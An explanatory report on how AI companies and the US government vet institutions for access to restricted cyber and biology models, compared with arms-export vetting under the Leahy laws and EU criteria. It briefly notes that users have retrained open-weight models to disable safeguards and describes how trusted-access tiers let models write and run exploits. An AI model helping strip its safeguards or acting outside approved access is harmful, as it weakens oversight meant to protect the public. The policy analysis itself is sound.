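# Conditioning access to frontier AI models on how recipients govern themselves

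## What does it mean to make access depend on how a recipient governs itself?

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. The company that controls it, the provider, decides who may use it. Providers sell most models openly but supply some only to institutions they have approved, such as ministries, police forces, firms and laboratories. These schemes are called trusted-access programmes. A provider running one can ask, among other things, how an applicant governs itself, meaning who oversees it, what rules bind its staff, how it has behaved before and what would stop it from doing harm. Judging a recipient on those grounds is called institutional vetting.

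The European Union spent part of 2026 negotiating for its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to get access to one of these models, Mythos 5, from the American company Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as more effective at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model of the time and all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, the public version of the same underlying model, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners for defensive work. On 10 September, an EU spokesman confirmed that ENISA had the model and was testing it, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

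A provider that receives such a request can easily establish that the agency exists and that its job is to defend networks, but it is harder to establish who supervises the agency. An agency that uses a tool to find an unknown flaw in hospital software can tell the maker, who can repair it, or keep quiet and use the flaw to break in. What the agency will do depends on whom it answers to, whether it has a written rule on disclosing flaws, who can inspect its work, and what happens to an employee who ignores the rule. Agencies with nearly the same job differ a good deal in these respects. Britain's national cyber centre, for example, is part of GCHQ, the signals-intelligence service, which has reasons to want some flaws repaired and others left unrepaired.

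### Four checks that look alike

The simplest check is whether the applicant is who it claims to be, but even that can fail. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals, the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody. A ministry's identity is almost trivial to confirm, but confirming it doesn't show how the ministry behaves.

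An applicant's governance is distinct from its stated purpose and its later conduct. Anthropic's partners, for example, receive Mythos 5 for defensive cybersecurity, and an applicant can state that purpose sincerely. Governance concerns whether anyone inside or outside the institution could hold the applicant to that statement once its priorities change. After access begins, the provider learns about the applicant's conduct by monitoring use where it can.

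Real agreements mix these together, which is why they get confused. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a contract that lets the American military use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", with stated exclusions such as domestic surveillance of Americans. To monitor whether the department respects those exclusions, OpenAI runs the models on cloud servers with its own automated filters. The contract's language looks like a limit on purpose, but much of it consists of references to the Fourth Amendment, surveillance statutes and the department's own directive on autonomous weapons. A promise to obey the law is only as strong as its enforcement by courts, inspectors and in-house lawyers, so this limit on purpose depends largely on governance. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today, so loosening them later would not widen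 the permitted uses, but this doesn't help if nobody enforces them.

### What a provider can take back

A model's weights are the numbers it acquired in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Frontier providers mostly keep the weights and offer hosted access, in which a user sends a request over the internet to servers that run the model and return the answer. The servers belong to the provider or a partner cloud company. A provider can also give the weights to a single recipient or publish them.

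Hosted access can end within hours. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received the US order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June and began disabling both models for all customers, although it said hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5. Service returned on 1 July. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that some of the roughly 200 organisations with an earlier version, Mythos Preview, kept it during the shutdown, including the security firm Dragos and the network-equipment maker Cisco.

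A developer cannot condition access to published weights in this way. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a developer cannot recall weights once they are released, and users can more easily remove the safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that nobody can centrally monitor such models, and that users have already retrained thousands of them to disable their safeguards. Giving the weights privately to one recipient is less drastic, since a contract can forbid copying and require the file's return, but the provider has only the recipient's word that it has complied.

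Some arrangements fall in between. In August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that OpenAI's o3 model was running on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network that researchers from the American nuclear weapons laboratories share. On a machine like that, the customer controls when the model is shut off and presumably controls the logs.

Even under the best hosting arrangement, a provider can withdraw only future use of the model. The recipient still knows about any flaws the model has found and keeps any attack programs the model has written. Withdrawing access therefore limits the damage from a bad decision but doesn't undo the damage already done. The less a provider can withdraw, the more important it is to judge the recipient correctly at the start.

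### Words from the arms trade

Governments have faced similar choices about weapons for decades, and their terms are useful here. An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular buyer abroad. Control lists use technical specifications to identify the items that need a licence. A state can also require a licence for an unlisted item because of who will receive it or how they will use it, as Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, explains in an analysis of how these rules apply to AI.

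The end user is the institution that will finally use the item, which may not be the firm that pays for it. The end use is what that institution will do with it. An assurance is the recipient's promise about both. In Britain, this promise is made on a form. Under the government's *End-user undertaking (EUU) form guidance*, the end user, or a dealer who will hold the goods as stock, fills in the form, and the exporter submits it with the licence application. *Small arms*, a page from the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), describes such documents as a line of defence against diversion.

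Diversion means that an item reaches a user or serves a purpose that nobody approved. Small Arms Survey's *End-User Certification* (2008) defines it as a breakdown in the chain of control, before or after delivery. This includes a recipient breaking its own commitments on use, as well as a transfer to an unapproved user. Control therefore has to continue after delivery. *The Arms Trade Treaty* (2025), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), covers the duties of both importing and exporting states, and cooperation after delivery. End-use monitoring means checking, after delivery, who holds the item and what they do with it.

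When a cyber agency uses Mythos 5 to scan public-sector software, the agency is the end user, the scanning is the end use, and the agency's signature on Anthropic's terms is the assurance. An officer who lends the login to a domestic intelligence service has diverted the model. Misuse is broader than diversion and covers any use that violates the terms of supply, the law of war or human rights, including use by the approved agency itself and use that its national law allows. If the term excluded legal uses, it would be of little help with state customers, because a state can often make its own conduct legal.

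### Country, institution or unit

An assessor also has to decide what to assess. A country is the easiest choice, because others have already published governance indices, which score countries on rule of law, corruption or political freedom. But an index gives a whole state one score, so its health ministry and its secret police are rated the same.

In June 2026, *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that CISA, the American civilian cyber defence agency, had just obtained full use of the model, though without clear guidance from the White House. A week later, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that only some parts of the National Security Agency, the country's signals-intelligence service, had lost access. The White House imposed those limits, and they don't reflect a provider's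 finding about how either agency conducts itself. But they show that access to the same family of models can differ between two agencies of one state, and even within a single agency. OpenAI drew a similar line in its contract with the Department of War. The department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service, and any supply to them needs a new agreement.

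In September 2025, Microsoft disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for one unit within Israel's defence ministry but continued its work protecting the country's cybersecurity, as its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. States that give military aid sometimes set conditions for individual units too. In the United States, Leahy vetting bars aid to a foreign security unit credibly linked to gross human rights violations. Judging a unit instead of a whole country can better fit the judgement to the people who will use the item. It is also harder, because outsiders know far less about a unit than about a country, and because a unit can share what it has with other offices.

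### Two ways to be wrong

A false clearance is the approval of a recipient that later misuses what it receives. Microsoft's approval of its Israeli customer looks like one. The Guardian reported in August 2025, citing several people, that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store phone calls gathered through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's standard terms forbid that use. When Smith wrote, Microsoft was still reviewing the matter but had already found evidence supporting parts of the report, including figures on how much storage the ministry used in the Netherlands.

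A false refusal turns away a recipient that would have used the item properly, and ENISA's case comes close to being one. Anthropic had promised the agency Mythos 5 in June, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026). The American order then cut ENISA off. It received the model three months after the first selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026), and lost time it could have spent testing what Mythos 5 finds. The order was based on nationality and included no finding about ENISA. Constantin observed that who kept access depended on the export rule, not on merit. OpenAI had already given its latest models to ENISA, which was under the same supervision.

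That case is known because the European Commission talks to journalists. Most false refusals are never detected, because a recipient that is refused access cannot show that it would have used the model properly.

### How far the comparison with arms holds

Arms transfers are a useful precedent because they present all the same difficulties as vetting an AI customer. The items are powerful, and the buyers are often sovereign states, which outsiders can't inspect without their consent and which keep much of what they do with the goods secret. The seller also has a reason to find the buyer acceptable, as AI providers do. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that giving the US government early access can help a provider win contracts, and that being known as a trusted partner may be worth money in itself. Decisions about access to models like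 Mythos are mostly months old, but the arms record covers decades, long enough to compare what assessors believed about a buyer with what the buyer did.

Four differences limit what one can carry over.

Unlike an anti-ship missile, a frontier model is general-purpose. Mythos 5's ability to find flaws in a program is equally useful for repairing the program and for breaking into it. Brockmann points out that export controls cannot cover every transfer of widely applicable models without seriously disrupting AI development and trade, and that states have never codified which military and security uses of AI carry overriding risks. A licensing officer can learn a lot from the stated end use of a missile, but a provider learns much less from the stated end use of a general-purpose model, so it has to rely more on its assessment of the recipient institution.

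Hosted use, on the other hand, can leave a log, and the provider can cut it off. SIPRI's analysis notes that export authorities struggle to detect software transfers because nothing physical crosses a border. A provider of hosted access may see a great deal. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5, partly so that it can investigate attempts to get round the safeguards, and no missile manufacturer has anything comparable. But providers don't always look. Microsoft, citing its customers' privacy, never opened the Israeli ministry's content and relied instead on its own financial statements, internal documents and emails. Smith acknowledged that The Guardian's sources had information the company could not access. A state customer with secrets will want terms that protect its content at least as strongly.

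States license arms exports, whereas access to a restricted AI model usually begins with a decision by the company that provides it. Smith reminded his staff that "Microsoft is not a government or a country" before explaining a decision about a foreign defence ministry. Anthropic has published its criteria, but RUSI finds that AI companies set terms ad hoc and without shared standards, and asks what recourse exists for those denied access. Governments also intervene. Besides the June order to Anthropic, Washington asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. A recipient may then have to satisfy both a company and a government, on different grounds.

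Finally, the product changes every few months, whereas a fighter aircraft stays in service for decades, which gives its exporter time for a slow assessment. By the time ENISA received Mythos 5, there was already a version 5.1, which Nieuws.nl noted stayed closed for the time being. Safeguards change quickly too. Anthropic trained a new filter for Fable 5 in under three weeks that June. Refusing access also becomes less effective over time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks, so an institution that a provider turns away may soon download a comparable model and run it unmonitored. A provider can't repeat a three-month assessment for every release, so in practice it approves an institution for models that neither of them has seen yet.

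## How do AI companies choose which institutions get access now?

Anthropic has said publicly that it weighs how much oversight a government customer has. The statement concerns exceptions to its usage rules, which otherwise forbid every customer from designing weapons, tracking people without their consent or breaking into other people's computers. A government agency can sometimes negotiate a contract that loosens these rules. According to Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, the company considers five things before it agrees:

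1. whether its models suit the proposed use;
2. what legal authority the agency has;
3. how willing the agency is to stay in dialogue with Anthropic;
4. what safeguards exist against misuse and mistakes;
5. how much independent and democratic oversight there is of the agency and its use of AI, including laws, regulations and public commitments.

The fifth factor is institutional vetting in the full sense, because it concerns people outside the agency who could stop the agency. The other factors can favor an agency that does poorly on the fifth. For example, a security service may have broad statutory authority and be willing to keep talking to its supplier, while no court or parliament reviews what it does. Anthropic gives the factors no weights, so nobody outside the company can tell how it would treat such a service. It also sets no minimum level of oversight, doesn't say who decides, and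 describes no appeal process. The contract's restrictions and safeguards only have to be adequate "in Anthropic's judgment".

Anthropic made the exceptions when it first offered its Claude 3 models to American intelligence agencies. They let selected agencies use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, and Anthropic's examples included combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence campaigns and warning of military activity early enough for diplomacy. The bans on disinformation, weapons design, censorship and malicious hacking stayed in place. The exceptions covered only models at AI Safety Level 2, one level in Anthropic's scale of precautions for increasingly dangerous models.

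Anthropic still has the policy but may have dropped the cap. Its help page still included the cap in December 2025, but in November 2026 its *Usage Policy* contained the clause on government contracts with no limit by safety level. If the cap is still in force, it rules out exceptions for Anthropic's strongest models, because the company placed Claude Opus 4 one safety level above the cap in May 2025. That would seem inconsistent with the company's direction. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported a plan to let customers such as the Defense Department conduct cyber operations with Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for government. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, during a dispute with the Pentagon over usage limits, that national security agencies were already using Claude extensively. But an agency can use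 a strong model under the ordinary rules, so extensive use doesn't show whether the cap is still in force.

### Glasswing and the programme that followed it

The exceptions govern what an agency may do with a model it already has. Anthropic has chosen the recipients of its strongest models separately and on other grounds.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations. *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the larger group as organisations that build or maintain critical software infrastructure. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for participants to search their own systems and open-source software for flaws.

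About 150 more organisations followed in June, in more than 15 countries and in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on the code of any of these organisations could be catastrophic. The company estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA had also received access, although ENISA then waited until about September for Mythos 5.

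This criterion measures how much harm an attack on the recipient would do, but not how much harm the recipient could do with the model. This omission hardly matters for software foundations or water companies, since few of them have any reason to attack anyone. It matters more for an organization like a state telecoms operator that works closely with an interior ministry, because the operator would meet the criterion just as easily.

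In June, Anthropic was still working on a formal programme for Mythos. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, which presumably favoured those with contacts there. In August, Anthropic widened access to Mythos 5's cyber abilities, partly through security companies' products, according to *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026), a notice from ThaiCERT, Thailand's national computer emergency team.

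Since 6 October, security teams have applied through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has three tiers, all of which include Mythos models. Defense Access covers work such as incident response and malware analysis, and individuals can apply for it too. Red Team Access also covers building attack tools and penetration testing, in which a team tries, with permission, to break into a system to find its weaknesses. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfer networks, and Anthropic is moving existing Glasswing members into it.

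Applicants for Defense Access prove their identity, describe their security work and attest to basic precautions such as multi-factor login. Anthropic aims to answer within two days, which leaves time for little more than checking a business registration. Red Team applicants must also attest to background checks, organisation-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic, and show that they are a genuine testing team. A company's in-house team needs proof of a security programme, such as a current ISO 27001 certificate (a common security standard) or a scheme, running for at least a year, that pays outsiders for finding bugs. The team must also name its leader, confirm that someone with authority over the target systems approves each test in advance, and supply professional certifications, published work or a redacted test report.

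A government red team supplies the same things as a bank, except proof of a security programme. The published list includes nothing about the law the team operates under, the court or inspector that can examine it, or whether it reports the flaws it finds to the software's maker.

Background checks and advance approval are a form of governance, but they mainly catch employees who act against the institution's wishes. If the institution's leaders order staff to misuse the model, the same controls help them do it discreetly. An agency that planned to break into a foreign network could not honestly confirm that the network's owner had agreed, but Anthropic asks only for a confirmation and would have to catch a false one later through monitoring.

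The programme does more to prevent diversion. Approval covers only work on the organisation's own code, products and infrastructure, plus independent bug-hunting within a scheme's rules. A security firm that wants to use Claude for clients needs separate approval. If the firm runs a service for clients, its own staff must operate the model, and the clients receive only finished work that those staff have reviewed. Red Team Access allows up to 75 users and Specialized Access up to 25, all from the team named in the application.

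Anthropic reviews every Specialized Access application in depth with the US government, so applicants may face harder questions than the published ones. They must show that they have authority to test such systems and explain what they cannot do in the tier below. Anthropic promises a decision by email or a request for more information, but it does not promise to give reasons. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic describes no appeal process. It can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

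### OpenAI's cyber programme

OpenAI wanted to give a larger group access from the start. Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI makes frontier model available to critical cyber defenders* (2026) quotes the company contrasting its approach with restricting advanced cyber abilities to a very small group of approved partners, presumably a reference to Glasswing.

OpenAI called its scheme Trusted Access for Cyber. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) demonstrates what approved users can get the models to do. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write a working attack on a publicly known flaw. The same model with trusted access wrote the attack but refused to run it against a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI was previewing with defenders of critical infrastructure, built a tool to run the attack and used it to break into a test service. OpenAI named Cisco, Intel, SentinelOne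 and Snyk among the companies it was working with.

OpenAI describes its framework, now called Daybreak Trusted Access, as "identity and trust-based". It has a Blue tier for defensive work, open to individuals as well as organisations, and a Red tier for organisations that do advanced security assessments. Access to GPT-6 Cyber requires separate approval, even for organisations in the Red tier. OpenAI evaluates applicants on identity and trust verification, risk, intended use and their ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. The last criterion favours applicants who would be useful, as Glasswing's does. OpenAI doesn't list an applicant's governance as a criterion, though it could consider it under risk.

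In June, OpenAI offered one route to access for individuals and another for organisations. Governments now have their own application, but OpenAI's public overview lists no separate criteria for them. According to the overview, a commercial contract doesn't guarantee access. The overview provides for neither an explanation of refusals nor an appeal.

### Biology, where governance is a stated condition

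OpenAI asks much more about governance when the model is for biology. In April 2026, it released GPT-Rosalind, a model for drug discovery and other life-sciences research. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), applicants must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit and have strong governance and safety oversight, including compliance and misuse-prevention controls. They must also keep the model secure and restricted to approved users.

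OpenAI has a reason to be stricter here because it trained the June version not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, though the model still refuses malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI also does not run automated filters that block dangerous answers as the model produces them. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) calls trusted access the "primary safeguard", so wrongly clearing an institution would remove most of the protection.

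Before granting access, OpenAI reviews the applicant's mission, its use case, its "research and operational governance" and its ability to control who uses the model. It then monitors for misuse, and it can require a customer to fix governance problems or lose access. Non-government applicants also go through business verification and compliance screening. Governments have a separate pathway for approved work on biosecurity, biosafety, public-health preparedness and biodefence.

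What counts as good governance is clearer in a related programme, which loosens the limits on OpenAI's mainline models for biology. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* says the company wants to distinguish "credible, well-governed life-sciences users" from people without a scientific need. The form has a box for the applicant to tick, to warrant that it has:

- misconduct policies and reporting channels, such as anonymous reporting;
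- basic controls on insider risk, such as periodic access reviews and, where appropriate, background checks;
- a named person responsible for insider threats and for overseeing use of the programme.

The customer must also report suspected misuse within 24 hours. Giving false information in the form is a material breach of contract, and OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion. Under an older scheme for selected institutions, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI weighs "governance and safety indicators" that include biosafety and security controls.

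These conditions are sensible for a university or a drug company, where the most likely danger is a rogue scientist or a stolen password. A state laboratory with a secret weapons programme could meet nearly all of them, since secret programmes also run background checks and review who has access. A reporting channel might help if a scientist objected, but not if the reports went to the people running the programme. The published conditions don't require oversight by an outside inspector, a legislature or a court. OpenAI's idea of governance is therefore narrower than the one in Anthropic's fifth factor, even though OpenAI applies it to a more dangerous product.

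OpenAI's early customers included Amgen, Moderna, the Allen Institute and Thermo Fisher Scientific. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* names among the first users of its biodefence programme Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, the vaccine coalition CEPI and Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which screens DNA orders. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a separate plan, with its own checks, for academic laboratories at American universities.

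Anthropic's biology access program came later. In August, the company was working with the US government to set up access to Mythos-class models for life scientists and had enrolled the first participants. Fable models still blocked professional biology and drug-development queries.

### Exclusion by country and owner

Geography and ownership rule out some applicants before anyone looks at their conduct. Anthropic has long refused to sell in certain "unsupported" regions, including China, but companies from those regions could still use Claude through subsidiaries elsewhere. In September 2025 it closed that gap by barring any organisation controlled through ownership from an unsupported region, wherever it operates. This includes any organisation more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a region. Anthropic argued that authoritarian governments can legally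 compel companies under their control to share data and cooperate with intelligence services. Its usage policy also forbids customers from helping others get round the regional rules.

The rule is a crude test of governance because it is based only on who can give the recipient orders, which matters but is not enough. It excludes a carefully run laboratory in Singapore if the majority owner is Chinese, whatever the laboratory's record. A police force in a supported country passes this stage however it behaves, because ownership tests were designed for companies.

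OpenAI has used geography more loosely. It offered GPT-Rosalind first to enterprise customers in the United States and opened it to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September 2026. It also extended the model to government agencies for public health and biodefence, choosing "select U.S. government and allied partners" without defining who counts as an ally.

### How the US government entered the choice

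President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that invited developers to let the government examine certain advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that the order expressly created no mandatory licensing.

Ten days later the Commerce Department turned to export controls, which HSF Kramer describes as their first use to restrict foreign access to frontier models. The directive of 12 June covered even foreign nationals living in the United States and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. In response, Anthropic shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that companies and government users in allied countries lost the models without warning or contractual remedy. *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) describes frustration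 across the cyber and technology sectors. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government. Anthropic changed its privacy policy so that it could collect data on citizenship and nationality.

The government began restoring customers' access on 26 June. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had worked with the government to address the models' risks. DW reported that more than 100 companies and institutions had been cleared for Mythos 5, and Anthropic described them as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The known criteria were nationality and a role in critical infrastructure. Officials may also have considered how these organisations govern themselves, but they didn't announce it.

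On the same day, OpenAI said its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, would go only to a "small group of trusted partners" that the administration had approved. Associated Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) also reports that the company said a government access process like this should not become the long-term default. The restriction on GPT-5.6 Sol lasted about two weeks. The Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June.

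The government stayed involved after that, although the evidence is thinner. CNBC reported on 17 July, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was now dictating which organisations could use frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) says the partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak needed government approval under a programme called Gold Eagle. The White House called participation voluntary, which CNBC's sources disputed. Anthropic's October rules support part of this account. They state that the US government takes part in reviewing Specialized Access, but mention no such role for the two lower tiers.

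In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, the consultant De Mooy (2026) counted roughly 100 approved organisations in August and found no published criteria for joining them. By then the White House had said it would keep its review framework secret. De Mooy accepts that some of the technical testing should be secret, but wants the government to publish who is eligible, explain its decisions in writing and allow an appeal to another authority. She notes that the government has published the technical thresholds in export-control rules for decades while keeping its assessment methods classified.

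### Who has access in December 2026

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that by late November vetted organisations could use the model of that name, the newest in its line, through the company's verification programmes for cybersecurity and life sciences.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. The verification programmes are now the published way for an outside organisation to get a model that the public can't. Anthropic said in October that every tier of the cyber programme would include new models as they came, so the security teams it has already approved are the most likely outside users of a model withheld from general release. A team approved in October, when the strongest model on offer was Mythos 5.1, could receive a much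 stronger one without applying again.

At OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber goes to Red-tier organisations with separate approval, and GPT-Rosalind to eligible organisations in any country where the programme operates.

The table compares the programmes. "None stated" means the company or government describes no such step in its public account of the programme.

| Programme | Main criteria | Governance assessed? | Who decides | Reasons for refusal | Appeal |
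|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's usage exceptions for governments | The five factors | Yes, including outside oversight | Anthropic | None stated | None stated |
| Project Glasswing, April to October 2026 | Importance of the applicant's software; security requirements | No published criterion | Anthropic; from July also the US government, according to CNBC | None stated | None stated |
| Anthropic's Defense and Red Team Access | Identity, security work, login and device security; proof of skill for Red Team | Internal controls only | Anthropic | None promised | None stated; may reapply after seven days |
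| Anthropic's Specialized Access | As for Red Team, plus authority to test critical systems and a need for the tier | Internal controls; further questions unpublished | Anthropic, in collaboration with the US government | None promised | None stated; may reapply after seven days |
| OpenAI's Daybreak Trusted Access | Identity and trust, risk, intended use, value to wider cybersecurity | Not listed | OpenAI; from July also the US government, according to CNBC | None stated | None stated |
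| GPT-Rosalind, including government access | Public benefit, governance, secure access | Yes, mainly internal controls | OpenAI | None stated | None stated |
| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research | Identity, research purpose, signed warranties | Yes, by the applicant's own warranty | OpenAI | None stated | None stated |
| US clearance for Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, June 2026 | US critical infrastructure for Mythos 5; unpublished for GPT-5.6 | Unknown | US government | None published | None stated |

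## How do arms-transfer regimes assess a recipient?

AI companies publish some of the factors they consider when an institution applies for access, but not how much evidence they need to reject it. Governments that supply arms have had to set that threshold in law. Their rules differ most in whom officials assess (a police unit, a country or a company) and in what officials must believe before they refuse.

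### Leahy vetting: has this unit committed a gross violation?

The Leahy laws, one for the State Department and one for the Defense Department, forbid American aid to a unit of a foreign security force if the US government has credible information that the unit has committed a gross violation of human rights. Congress had first tried a broader rule, barring security assistance in 1974 to any country with a "consistent pattern" of gross violations. Forty years later, the Congressional Research Service's *“Leahy Law” Human Rights Provisions and Security Assistance* found that officials had rarely if ever invoked that rule. Unit vetting presumably became routine partly because cutting off one battalion is much less drastic than cutting off an entire ally.

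According to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Human Rights* (2025), officials screen mainly for torture, extrajudicial killing, enforced disappearance and rape under colour of law. They apply the test to any body that a state authorises to use force, including police with powers to search and arrest. Corruption isn't a gross violation of human rights, though officials sometimes refuse aid over it as a matter of policy. Unlawful surveillance isn't one of the four main acts, so anyone applying this test to software would have to change it.

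The vetting runs in five steps:

1. An American office nominates a unit for aid, or a person for training. If it nominates a person, officials must vet that person's unit too.
2. Staff at the US embassy run consular, political, security and human rights checks, and judge how credible any damaging information is.
3. In most cases, officials in Washington vet the nominee again. The State Department's human rights bureau oversees the process, and since 2022 the department has had a gateway for reports from outside the government.
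4. If officials find credible information of a gross violation, they refuse. The State Department must then tell the foreign government why and help it, as far as practicable, to bring those responsible to justice. It must also name the barred unit publicly, unless the Secretary of State justifies secrecy to Congress.
5. The unit can become eligible again if its government deals with the people responsible.

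"Credible information" is a low standard. Congress has defined it for the State Department as information that "supports a reasonable belief that a violation has occurred", and officials can't dismiss a source solely because it has criticised US policy. Until 2011 the State Department's statute required credible "evidence". Congress changed the word so that nobody would need proof fit for an American court. It also changed "gross violations" to "a gross violation", so one is enough.

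Even a low standard of evidence requires someone to report abuses. A unit passes if officials have heard nothing about it, and some units have clean records because journalists and human rights groups can't work where those units operate.

Most nominees pass quickly. Officials vetted about 530,000 units from 2011 to 2013 and approved at least 90% of them, generally within ten days, according to a statement in the Congressional Record (2014) that used State Department figures. The statement counts all of these as units, but the Congressional Research Service describes the roughly 160,000 cases in fiscal year 2012 as a mix of units and individuals. Congress set aside $20 million for vetting in fiscal year 2024, which would be a little over $110 a case if the annual volume were still at its 2011 to 2013 average.

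The two laws set different conditions for restoring aid. The State Department can resume aid once the Secretary of State tells Congress that the unit's government is taking "effective steps" to hold the offenders to account. The Defense Department's law requires the government to have taken "all necessary corrective steps". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Human Rights Issues* (2017), neither law defined its phrase, and the departments issued a joint policy only in 2015. The Secretary of Defense can also waive the ban in "extraordinary circumstances" or make an exception for disaster relief and national security emergencies. The State Department's law has no such waiver.

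Leahy vetting comes closest to judging how an institution is governed when officials decide whether to restore a unit's aid, because they have to find out whether the state punishes its own officers. A former State Department official who took over the vetting in 2013 wrote in Just Security that promoting accountability is its second, less often acknowledged purpose. But officials consider this question only after someone has committed a violation. If a unit has no violations on file, they don't have to check whether it answers to a court or an inspector.

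Sometimes nobody knows which unit will receive the aid, for instance when ammunition goes into a common stockpile. Since 2022 the State Department has had to give the recipient government a list of barred units in these cases, and the government must agree in writing to keep the aid from them. The department then relies on this assurance instead of checking the unit that receives the aid.

### The EU's criteria: is there a clear risk?

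European governments assess a recipient's future as well as its past. Under Common Position 2008/944/CFSP, every EU member state must judge each application for an arms export licence against eight criteria. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/779* (2025) revised the criteria in April 2025 and set the next review for 2030.

| Criterion | Subject | When officials must refuse | Does it concern the recipient's own governance? |
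|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The exporting state's obligations, such as embargoes | If approval would be inconsistent with them | No |
| 2 | Human rights and the law of war in the recipient country | If there is a clear risk that the item might serve repression or other serious violations | Yes |
| 3 | Tension or conflict inside the country | If the item would provoke, prolong or aggravate it | Hardly |
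| 4 | Regional peace | If there is a clear risk that the recipient would use the item aggressively | Partly, through past threats of force |
| 5 | Security of EU members and their allies | No fixed point | No |
| 6 | The buyer's attitude to terrorism, its alliances and its respect for international law | No fixed point | Yes |
| 7 | Diversion or unwanted re-export | No fixed point | Yes, through its controls and its record |
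| 8 | The country's economy and development | No fixed point | Partly, through its spending priorities |

Criteria 2, 6 and 7 concern governance most directly, but only Criterion 2 can oblige officials to refuse a licence. Criterion 7 requires them to consider whether the recipient can protect the equipment, controls its own exports and has kept earlier promises about re-export, but they may still grant the licence if it does badly on all three.

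Under Criterion 2, officials must refuse an export if there is a "clear risk" that the equipment "might" be used for internal repression or other serious violations of human rights. The Council of the European Union's *User's Guide to Council Common Position 2008/944/CFSP* (2025), written for licensing officials, explains that this takes less evidence than a clear risk that the equipment *will* be used that way. Officials can therefore refuse exports to a force that has never harmed anyone, which they could not do under the Leahy laws.

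The guide also lists things for officials to check, including constitutional protection of human rights, police training, impunity for past abuses, and independent monitoring bodies. Officials should ask whether the state has let outsiders investigate alleged abuses and what it did with the findings. They should also consider upcoming events that could set off repression, such as an election. This guidance is the closest equivalent in arms-transfer rules to Anthropic's fifth factor, the oversight of a government customer, and is much more specific.

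According to the guide, a long time without a well-publicised case of repression is "not on its own a reliable measure" that the risk has gone. A change of government or a real reform can count in the recipient's favour. Isolated breaches of the law of war need not block a sale, but a pattern of breaches, or a failure to punish them, should cause serious concern.

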